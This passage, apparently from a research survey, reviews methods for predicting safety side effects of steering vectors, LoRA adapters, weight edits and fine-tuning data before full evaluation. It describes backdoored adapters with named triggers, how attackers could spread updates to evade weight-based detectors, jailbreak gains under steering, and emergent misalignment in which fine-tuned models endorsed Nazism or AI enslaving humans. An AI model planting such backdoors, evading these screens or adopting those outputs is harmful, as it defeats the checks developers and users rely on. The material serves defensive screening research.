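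Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on held-out cases. They used it to rank the behaviours that a new vector would raise or lower, and to rank vectors by their effect on a new behaviour. They compared the results with plain cosine and with "whitened" cosine, which corrects for the tendency of all steering vectors to point broadly the same way. The figures are average rank correlations with the measured effects.

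| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking behaviours for a new vector** | | | |
| Plain cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Adjusted cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Propagation forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| **Ranking vectors for a new behaviour** | | | |
| Plain cosine | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Adjusted cosine | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Propagation forecast | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

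The lower half of the table is the half that matters for triage, because a team deciding which of its 50 vectors to test for lost refusals has to rank them by their effect on one behaviour. The forecast's correlations there are 0.27 to 0.37, well below the 0.79 to 0.89 that measurement noise would allow. Adjusted cosine did about as well on the two Gemma models. But a team couldn't have known beforehand which cosine to use, since the adjustment improved predictions on Gemma and made them slightly worse on Qwen.

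These figures are also favourable because they cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Over all 67 behaviours, the correlations for ranking vectors drop to 0.16, 0.23 and 0.30. For safety behaviours, Ong and colleagues report only how well the forecast ranks behaviours for a new vector, and only on two of the models. Over ten safety behaviours, the correlation was 0.11 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.07 on Qwen2.5-7B. Over the four most central ones, it was 0.18 and 0.23, but a ranking of four items is very noisy.

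The forecast predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest forecasts, it got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity was right 66 to 75 percent of the time on the pairs it ranked highest, which is too similar to show which method is better. The size of an effect depends mainly on the behaviour, because some behaviours shift under almost any vector. Choosing the behaviours that usually shift most identified the largest effects better than the forecast did.

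Because the forecasts predict the size of effects poorly, a screen based on them would have low sensitivity, and a team that used it to decide which vectors to release would miss many of the largest effects. If the team flagged the tenth of vector-behaviour pairs with the largest forecasts, it would catch only 18 to 23 percent of the largest effects. If it flagged half of all pairs, it would catch 62 to 69 percent, compared with 50 percent if it flagged half at random.

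The length of Wv is a simpler predictor that needs neither probes nor a judge, and it may be more useful for triage. It ranked vectors by their total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Some of this reflects steering strength, because Ong and colleagues applied the more disruptive vectors at lower strengths. When they controlled for strength, the correlations were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the lowest, for Gemma-3-4B, could be due to chance. A vector can also have large side effects on a model's tone and formatting without making it less safe, and nobody has published a test of whether the length of Wv predicts lost refusals.

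Better probes would probably help more than a better map. When Ong and colleagues ran each vector and fed the true shift in activations to the same probes, the correlations for ranking vectors were 0.27, 0.37 and 0.35 on the three models, about the same as the forecast's. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects and used them on the true shifts, the correlations for a new vector rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This method requires running the new vector and having a stock of vectors whose side effects the team has already measured. Even without new probes, a team with such a stock can copy the measured side effects of the most similar earlier vector, which gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.52, better than the forecast on all three models.

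### Choosing features from a dictionary

Not every steering vector comes from comparing prompts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Nearly all the z values are zero for any one activation. Each entry in the dictionary is a *feature*, and people can often recognise what activates it, such as Portuguese text or a mention of a brand. To steer with a feature, a developer adds its direction d to the activations. The concept directions that Korznikov and colleagues tried were features. Since a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B may hold 32,000 or 128,000 features, choosing among them is a screening problem.

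In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered four models with 300 features each and measured two side effects. *Stability* is high when a feature shifts the model's next-token scores in the same direction in every context. *Collateral* is the number of other features that change noticeably a few layers later, divided by the size of the steered feature's effect on the output.

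The static predictors fell into four families. Geometry covers the length of a feature's direction and how *crowded* it is, meaning how close its nearest neighbours in the dictionary are. Activation statistics cover how often and how strongly the feature is active in ordinary text, and co-activation statistics cover which other features are active with it. The *direct-logit footprint* is the change in next-token scores that the direction would cause if it went straight to the output layer. The reasoning is similar to that behind the propagation map. For a small push, the change in a later feature is roughly the dot product of d with the direction that feature is sensitive to, so a direction with many close neighbours is likely to disturb many of them.

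Duan fitted a formula to some of the measured features and used it to rank features left out of the fitting. Duan then took 25 to 32 features from the clean end of the ranking and the same number from the messy end, and steered the model on new text with the features in each group. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Strongest single predictor | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral: clean / messy |
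|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding | 0.61 / 0.54* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | Direct-logit footprint | 0.88 / 0.80* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the direction that detects the feature | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct-logit footprint | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28* |

Higher stability and lower collateral are better. The screen improved both only on GPT-2-small, a 2019 model, and the collateral improvement there was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest and most modern of the four models, the screen cut collateral by about a quarter and left stability unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B the benefit was tiny, and the features it predicted to be clean were, if anything, less stable.

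The useful predictor changed from model to model, probably because the dictionaries differ. Feature directions are most crowded in the dictionaries for GPT-2-small and Pythia-70M, where crowding was a useful predictor. Gemma's dictionary is much less crowded, but many more of its features are active together. Llama's features vary most in their direct effect on the output, and the direct-logit footprint worked well for that model. Duan acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. Changing only Llama's dictionary, from 32,000 features to 128,000, moved the benefit from collateral to stability.

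A team therefore can't reuse a formula from another model, or even from another dictionary for the same model. It would have to steer with a few hundred features and measure the results before it could screen the rest. Steering that has few side effects can still be unsafe. A feature that suppressed refusals in every context and disturbed nothing else would get excellent scores on both measures.

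### Reading the first few tokens

Running the steered model very briefly is a middle option between using a static predictor and generating a full set of answers. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or writing like a caring friend, and produced 1.4 million answers. A judge labelled each answer as understeered if the concept didn't appear, oversteered if the answer no longer made sense, and successful otherwise.

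To predict the label early, the researchers let the steered model generate only six tokens. They then ran the unsteered model once over the same tokens, so that any difference in activations came from the vector. An ensemble of decision trees predicted the label from features of these differences, such as how far the vector had pushed each activation and how much of the push still pointed along the vector. On concepts that the trees hadn't seen in training, the macro-F1 score was about 0.72 for vectors built from differences of averages, and 0.65 to 0.69 for vectors built from a trained classifier. F1 combines the share of a class that a predictor finds with the share of its guesses of that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages this score over the three classes. The first two tokens supplied more than three-quarters of the useful information.

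Fan and colleagues used the predictor to find a steering strength that works. Their search succeeded about 98 percent as often as trying every strength and generated about 11 percent as many tokens. Much of that reduction is possible without a predictor, because a search that raises the strength step by step and stops at the first success generates about a quarter as many tokens as trying every strength.

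None of this predicts side effects on safety. It can still reduce the number of vectors that need a full evaluation, because a team won't release a vector that doesn't work. The trees recognised 87 to 93 percent of oversteered answers, so a team could discard settings that garble the text before testing them for harm. In *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues do some of this screening without running the steered model. They measure how well the example activations used to build a vector separate along its direction. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, they could identify the best layer for steering from this measure on five sets of behavioural questions.

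The same method might work for refusals if someone trained the trees on harmful requests and labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. Warning signs should appear early, since Xiong and colleagues found that their vectors made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the model's representation of harmful prompts towards that of harmless ones. Generating six tokens for each of 100 harmful requests would take a small fraction of the computation needed for 100 complete answers and, unlike the cosine check, would measure the vector's effect at the strength actually used. This extrapolates from predicting steering success to predicting steering harm, so it would need its own test.

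### What ordinary checks overlook

Developers who test a steered model often check that it still writes fluently and scores well on a knowledge benchmark such as MMLU. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks. Most checked fluency or general performance, two checked behaviour closely related to the target, and none checked whether that behaviour held up under attack.

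General benchmarks are a particularly bad guide to these side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, applied five steering methods to three models and tested them on 17 datasets. They summarised side effects as the root mean square change on all the datasets that a vector wasn't meant to affect:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 percent. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and in moral and political judgements. Vectors meant to reduce one kind of hallucination shifted Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. In one setting, such a vector also partly jailbroke the Llama model, although the method was supposed to limit side effects by steering only when needed. Because the changes are squared, improvements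 raise the figure as well as damage, so a high figure is a reason to look closer but doesn't measure harm.

Safety benchmarks can also disagree with each other. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique that adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that the weights don't have to learn the trait. For any one model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the steering strengths they tried, and the text stayed coherent. Yet a vector for hallucination, a trait with no obvious connection to safety, cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 72.3 to 4.4 percent on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

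The measured side effects of a sycophancy vector depended on the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench showed no change, StrongREJECT showed an improvement from 67 to 61 percent, and compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent. These are single runs, so the 6-point difference on StrongREJECT could be noise, but the 17-point rise on XSTest is a large effect to miss. A team that used only HarmBench as its full evaluation would judge this vector harmless and count any screen's flag on it as a false alarm.

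The most serious omission is attacks. In the experiments by Goyal and Daumé, a vector built from average differences reduced needless refusals on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and lowered its safety score on direct harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93. When they put a jailbreak in front of the same requests, the vector lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27, even though they had included examples of proper refusals when building it. Li and colleagues also found larger effects under attack. Without an attack, their vectors usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points, but with a simple attack some raised it by more than 30. A cascade that runs a short behavioural test between the static predictor and the full evaluation should therefore include at least one simple attack in that test, even if that means using fewer prompts.

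## Reading risk from changed weights

A team can compare two steering vectors in a single calculation because each is one list of numbers, but a LoRA adapter changes dozens of matrices, which the team has to summarise first. Every summary starts from ΔW, the difference between the changed weights and the original ones, which for a LoRA adapter is the product BA. The summaries are all static predictors, which a team can compute from the stored files alone.

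### Size, shape and direction

One adapter's B can't be compared directly with another's, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product the same. Two adapters with identical effects can therefore have very different files. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *W2T* by working from the product. They trained a network to predict how well adapters for Llama-3.2-3B would answer school science questions. On adapters the network hadn't seen, predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of 0.95, so the weights hold some information about behaviour. But the same method could barely identify which emotions an adapter's training texts had expressed (AUROC 0.61), and the researchers didn't test it on safety.

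Most summaries of ΔW use its *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The u's are perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the v's. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, multiplied by σ₁, the largest of the *singular values*. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight non-zero singular values in each matrix it changes. Han and colleagues compute them from a small r by r matrix instead of the full product, which cut the time from 73 milliseconds to 0.8.

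The overall size of the update is its Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²). To describe its shape, let pₖ be each singular value's share of their total. Then

entropy H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ)

effective rank = e^H

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the update. *Stable rank*, a similar measure, is the update's squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value.

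A 2×2 update with rows (4, 3) and (3, 4) differs from one with rows (4, 3) and (−3, 4) only in the sign of one entry.

| | Concentrated: (4, 3), (3, 4) | Spread: (4, 3), (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 7 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Frobenius norm | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Largest value's share | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | 1.46 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1.02 | 2 |

The concentrated update multiplies an input along (1, 1) by 7 and an input along (1, −1) by 1. The spread update multiplies the length of every input by 5. A detector that measured only the size of an update would give both the same score.

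Shape also doesn't show which direction an update affects most. An update with rows (4, −3) and (−3, 4) also has singular values of 7 and 1, so it matches the concentrated update on every line of the table. But its strongest effect is along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the concentrated update's strongest direction. A team can detect this difference by computing the cosine between a new adapter's leading directions and the average leading directions of adapters it knows to be good.

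The comparison with good adapters matters because fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other even when their purposes differ. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scores how strongly a fine-tune has acted on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes. A high score therefore means little until a team knows which scores are normal for that base model, which requires at least five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model.

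### A classifier for altered adapters

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested all these measures on 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy adapters, trained on the better answers from a public set of paired answers that Anthropic had collected. Paul trained another fourteen with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair over the other, but swapped the labels so that the model learned to favour the worse one. Eight of these used pairs about harmlessness and six used pairs about helpfulness. Paul made ten more without training, by writing steering vectors into the adapters' matrices. The last four came from an earlier trial.

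A classifier fitted to 23 adapters sorted another 11 into healthy and altered without a mistake. However, all the healthy adapters and none of the altered ones came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. A fairer comparison is between the two groups of DPO adapters, which Paul trained with the same settings on different pairs. The classifier also separated these perfectly, but the test included only five adapters. When Paul gave it only one of the two kinds of matrix that the adapters change, the AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1. Paul also trained the two groups on different conversations, so even a perfect score could reflect their subject matter.

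The classifier relied mainly on direction features, giving them on average about 10 times the weight of shape features and 30 times the weight of size features. In a pilot study, Paul found that the altered adapters' behaviour had changed the most after 600 training steps, but their overall norm and ranks were still within 4 percent of the healthy average, so a screen based only on those measures would have missed them.

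Screening image-model adapters gives a similar ranking of features. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for a way to detect adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. Moderators can't run the reference test on these adapters because generating the images may itself be illegal. On 957 adapters trained on harmless subjects, a classifier using only the leading direction u₁ of each matrix identified the subject with an AUROC of 0.979, versus 0.850 using the norms. The team used the age of the people in innocent pictures as a stand-in for the real target, so the detection rate on abusive adapters is unknown.

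Identifying how someone trained an adapter is useful for triage only if it also predicts harm. Paul gave the adapters 330 harmful instructions and had a small safety classifier, Llama Guard, judge the answers. The adapters with inverted harmlessness preferences complied 26.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy ones. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the weight-based score and the compliance rate had a rank correlation of 0.72.

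That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the score was nearly a yes-or-no label, with healthy adapters at about 0.001 and DPO adapters at about 0.999. Again, the score did not separate training method from harm. The classifier also gave high scores to the adapters with inverted helpfulness preferences, which complied only 15.3 percent of the time. If a team's margin for harm were five percentage points, the average adapter in that group would be a false alarm. Among the adapters with inverted harmlessness preferences, the plain Frobenius norm ranked compliance almost perfectly, at about 0.99, and longer training had raised both the norm and compliance. The norm may therefore help a team estimate how harmful an adapter is once the team knows what kind of training produced it.

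### The reversed ranking

Paul next trained a classifier on only healthy and DPO adapters, then tested it on the steering-derived ones. It rated every steering-derived adapter healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUROC of 0.00. A score so far below chance means the classifier detected a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction. Paul's explanation is that training spreads a change over many directions, while writing a steering vector into the weights makes an update of nearly rank one, and the classifier had learned to recognize only the first kind.

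The AUROC compares two kinds of altered adapter, so it doesn't show where the steering-derived adapters ranked against the healthy ones. Paul nevertheless concludes that a monitor trained on DPO would classify steering-based attacks as safe, and recommends a separate calibration for each training method.

A bigger problem with the experiment is that the steering-derived adapters didn't work. At every strength Paul tried, they produced broken, repetitive text. Llama Guard marked 99.4 percent of it as unsafe, but GPT-4o, a stronger model that Paul used to check the verdicts, found nothing harmful in 300 answers. A team that trusted Llama Guard would have recorded that the static classifier had badly missed harmful adapters, when the adapters were only useless. A quick check for coherent text before the safety judge would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the ranking would also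 reverse for an adapter that wrote fluently and did harm.

### Measuring the distance to harmful training

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* goes some way to answering this. In that paper, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a score called TRACE from adapters whose training they controlled. They trained some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some on ordinary chat, mathematics and code. They averaged the harmful updates into one reference, C, and the other two kinds into another, N. For a new update, they then found the non-negative amounts of C and N that fit it best:

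ΔW ≈ γ₁C + γ₂N

score = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

A score near 1 means that the update resembles one produced by harmful training. Four to eight reference adapters of each kind were enough, so a team would have to train 12 to 24 adapters, some of them deliberately harmful, for each base model before it could screen anything.

Bao and colleagues avoided the weakness in Paul's design by training adapters in matched pairs. They trained both adapters in a pair on the same harmful requests, in the same order and with the same settings, but trained one to answer and the other to refuse. Classifying the adapters with TRACE gave an average AUROC of 0.99 across four models with seven or eight billion weights. Using the size of the update gave 0.74, and using five spectral statistics per matrix, without any measure of direction, gave 0.68.

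Small amounts of harmful data were harder to detect. TRACE separated harmful adapters from benign ones almost perfectly when 5 percent of the training examples were harmful, but its AUROC was only 0.72 at 1 percent. Changes to the learning rate, the length of training or the adapter's rank barely affected how TRACE ordered adapters. It also worked on full fine-tunes when the references were LoRA adapters, a better result across methods than Paul's.

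The score also correlated with behaviour. Bao and colleagues attacked 300 saved versions of the adapters with four automated jailbreak methods, and the rank correlation between score and attack success ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model. Much of this correlation came from differences between kinds of training. When they controlled for the kind and length of training, the correlations fell to 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and −0.18.

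This matters for ordinary triage because benign data can also cause damage, as it did to the adapter that Guo and colleagues trained on 5,000 general instructions. TRACE uses adapters trained on ordinary chat, mathematics and code as its harmless baseline, so it would probably give that adapter a reassuring score. A method that detects what an adapter was trained to do has no obvious way to detect unintended harm.

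Bao and colleagues also tried TRACE on adapters with working backdoors, and the reversal appeared again. With half the training data poisoned, the trigger produced toxic text more than 99 percent of the time, while toxicity on normal prompts stayed at about 0.4 percent. TRACE rated the backdoored adapters safer than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.23 overall and 0.00 at the two highest rates of poisoning. Adding backdoored adapters as a third reference raised the overall AUROC to 0.72 with 24 adapters per model, but only to 0.35 with eight. These numbers are rough because the test used just five clean adapters per model. Still, together with Paul's result, they suggest that a low score from a weight-based screen is meaningful only for the kinds of change its builders included when building it.

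### Looking for backdoors

Backdoors are the strongest reason to read weights. A behavioural test finds a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger, but the weights contain the hidden behaviour even when nothing triggers it. A backdoor also tends to link a simple trigger to a simple response, which could produce a concentrated spectrum.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea. They computed 20 numbers per adapter, five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. The five are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest. They fitted separate detectors for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families, each on 400 benign and 100 poisoned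 adapters. Each detector then classified 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters without error.

No single statistic would have done as well. Averaged over the four matrices, kurtosis alone reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma, where entropy was best. The Frobenius norm was only slightly better than chance throughout, at 0.57 to 0.61.

Zero misses in 50 is a good result, but at 95 percent confidence each detector's true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, or about one backdoor in 17. This is the miss rate m at which the chance of catching 50 poisoned adapters in a row, (1 − m)⁵⁰, equals 0.05. For five adapters, the most that any one class contributed to Paul's tests, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 45 percent.

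The bound also holds only for backdoors like those in the test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with the same three poisoning rates in fitting and testing. They assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and acknowledge that an attacker who did could train an adapter to spread the change over more directions. This assumption is reasonable for a team screening its own adapters for accidents, but much less so for adapters downloaded from strangers.

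Weight-based detectors can be fragile even when no one is trying to evade them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured how much the size of the update varied between matrices. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this measure separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion version, its AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random seed used in training affected it more than the poisoning did. The cut-offs also didn't carry over between adapter ranks. One set for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A team can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and set a cut-off for each, but only if it knows that the cut-off depends on rank. Lelle's behavioural check, which ran the adapter on varied prefixes, could use the same cut-off when the model changed.

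A language model can also look for risk in a weight change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a very small Gemma model to write code, sometimes with a backdoor that sent web requests to a different host. A script listed the words that each weight change favoured on a page, and a language model read that page and a short brief on what the fine-tune was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and only 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the change of host was intentional, it flagged only one of the 47, as a reviewer would want. But Bulut couldn't show that the language model did better than a simple script applying fixed rules to the same page.

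The method flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Bulut then gave the language model a different page, which listed the words that the changed model had become more likely to write than the original on six example tasks. With this page, the language model flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes. The comparison took twelve short runs, none of which included the trigger. For triaging LoRA adapters, running the model briefly may be a better first test than doing calculations on the weights.

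*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, that combines weight analysis with monitoring. The method takes the top singular directions of the weight change and watches for activity along them while the model is in use. On two published collections of backdoored models, it stopped up to 100 percent of triggered requests with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. This monitoring could limit the harm from an adapter that the screen wrongly released, but it doesn't help a team decide which adapters to test. Bao and colleagues adapted the weight analysis, without the monitoring, into a score for whole adapters, and the score did only slightly better than guessing.

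### Facts edited into the weights

ROME (2022) was followed by MEMIT, which makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Most of the measures described above don't help with a single ROME edit. The edit adds one rank-one term, abᵀ, so it has one non-zero singular value, its entropy is always 0, and its effective rank is always 1. Only its size and direction can distinguish a dangerous edit from a harmless one.

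Edits can have side effects worth predicting. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model's free-form answers before and after a set of ROME edits, one of which concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers to unrelated questions, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard benchmark that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change.

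The usual way to measure such spillover is to run the edited model. For example, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the original and edited models questions that the edit shouldn't affect, and compares their probabilities for the next token, p before the edit and p* after it:

D = Σ p log(p / p*)

The sum runs over all tokens, and D is zero if the edit changed nothing. Computing D requires no judge and only one token per question, so it would fit well near the start of a cascade. But D measures any change, so a harmless change of wording raises it just as a lost refusal does.

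The closest work a brief search found on forecasting risk before running anything is *SetKE* (2025), which locates the neurons GPT-2 uses for facts that share an element, such as the same subject. The neurons for different facts overlapped heavily, and repeated edits to them tended to overwrite earlier ones. A team could turn this overlap into a warning score, but the study is about lost facts and doesn't test whether overlap predicts harmful answers. A longer search might find something better.

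Kim and colleagues' backdoor removal did less damage when they protected the refusal directions, which suggests scoring a weight change's safety risk by its overlap with those directions. For a ROME edit, a team could compare the output direction, a, with the refusal directions and use b to estimate which prompts would trigger the edit. The score may be only modestly useful, because cosine similarity with refusal directions has worked poorly as a predictor for steering vectors.

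Changed weights are also hard to interpret because an edit may not act where it is stored. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT succeed by hijacking the model's attention and leave the old fact in place. In its experiments, a mask trained on a few edits switched off selected parts of the network and restored the original answers for other edited facts. If the paper is right, two edits could look alike in the changed matrix but have different effects later in the network.

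Finally, a team that screens edits one at a time could pass every edit in a series that does damage as a whole. *KLOD* (2026) cites studies from 2024 in which models lost earlier edits or got worse at other tasks as the number of edits grew. The team would do better to compare the current weights with the original model's after each batch. A thousand rank-one edits to the same matrix can add up to an update of rank 1,000, so the update's entropy and effective rank become informative again. It is not known whether they would have revealed the damage that Anand measured after 1,000 edits, but a team could check this on its own edited models in an afternoon.

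## Predicting harm from training data before fine-tuning

Scores based on an adapter's weights can be computed only after training, and they are weakest at detecting harm that nobody intended. If a team could tell from the training data which fine-tunes were likely to produce harmful models, it could fix the data before training, or give those models the full evaluation first.

### Narrow flaws and broad misbehaviour

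The hardest harm to foresee is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow, flawed task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole that no comment pointed out. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions unrelated to programming, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

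These rates depend heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 percent on a longer set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals in most of the earlier examples. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, and when Betley and colleagues trained models to comply with such requests, those models didn't become broadly misaligned. A cascade whose short behavioural test contains only harmful requests could therefore pass a model with emergent misalignment, so the test also needs some ordinary questions.

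### What reading the data leaves open

A reviewer who searched the coding data for security holes would have found thousands, but couldn't have told from them whether the model would become misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, with the requests changed so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example to teach a class. That model did not become similarly misaligned. Their explanation is that the model learns from the intent the data imply as well as from the code.

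Data that causes harm can also look harmless. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that other datasets that have caused misalignment include aesthetic preferences, as well as sets of individually harmless facts that together suggest a certain persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a group of experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the original emergent misalignment result.

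The outcome of fine-tuning also depends on the model. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on the same insecure code and had a judge score their alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42, but GPT-4o fell only to 68. Secure code, intended as a harmless control, left both GPT models' scores about the same but lowered Qwen3-235B's from 93 to 82. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. A score based only on the training data will therefore be wrong for some models.

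### A benchmark for forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question covers one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 *failure modes*, which are kinds of misbehaviour such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset would make that misbehaviour meaningfully more common.

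Ten of the datasets contain a deliberate flaw in one field, such as sycophantic business advice or made-up medical statistics. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that a GPT-5 monitor didn't flag as unsafe, so an ordinary content filter would probably pass them. Six more contain questions with accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy. The other 16 come from two public training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and in most of them flawed examples make up 10, 25 or 50 percent of the data.

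To find the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, 20 times each. Exactly one option in each question is misaligned. In a sycophancy question, for instance, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the idea. The answer to a forecasting question is yes only if the fine-tuned model passes two checks:

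- It picks the misaligned options more often than the original model did, and a significance test that compares the two question by question gives p < 0.05.
- The average rise is larger than μ + Kσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after six harmless fine-tunes of the same model, and K is a multiplier set so that at most 5 percent of harmless fine-tunes pass.

Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for the test, so every test question combined a new model with new data. A developer who has results only from older models would face the same situation. The answer was yes for 95 of the 426 test questions, a base rate of 22 percent.

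### Four signals and a formula

The forecaster that did best uses four numbers:

- **α, the failure mode's base rate.** This is how often the misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs on other data and weaker models.
- **γ, the coherence of the flaw.** GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses the report to score how consistently and deliberately the data push towards the failure mode. The score is the average of five readings.
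- **B, broad spillover.** This is the dataset's highest γ for any failure mode. A dataset that pushes hard in one direction tends to cause several kinds of misbehaviour, and the correlation between B and the number that increased was 0.79.
- **b, the model's prior tendency.** This is how often the model picks the misaligned option before any fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues put each signal on a common scale, where 0 is the average over the training runs and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They then combined them by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

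z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If all four signals are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12 percent. For a dataset with B and γ both one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 48 percent. If the failure mode is also one that often increases (α = 1), the forecast rises to 71 percent.

The weight on γ is negative because B is the maximum of the γ scores, so the two signals are almost the same number (their correlation is 0.97) and γ serves as a slight correction to B. The negative weight need not mean that a more coherent flaw is safer. Dropping γ barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.802 instead of 0.797 in a version fitted to slightly less data.

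### How well the forecaster ranks risks

| Method | AUROC on the test questions |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.68 |
| The failure mode's base rate alone | 0.71 |
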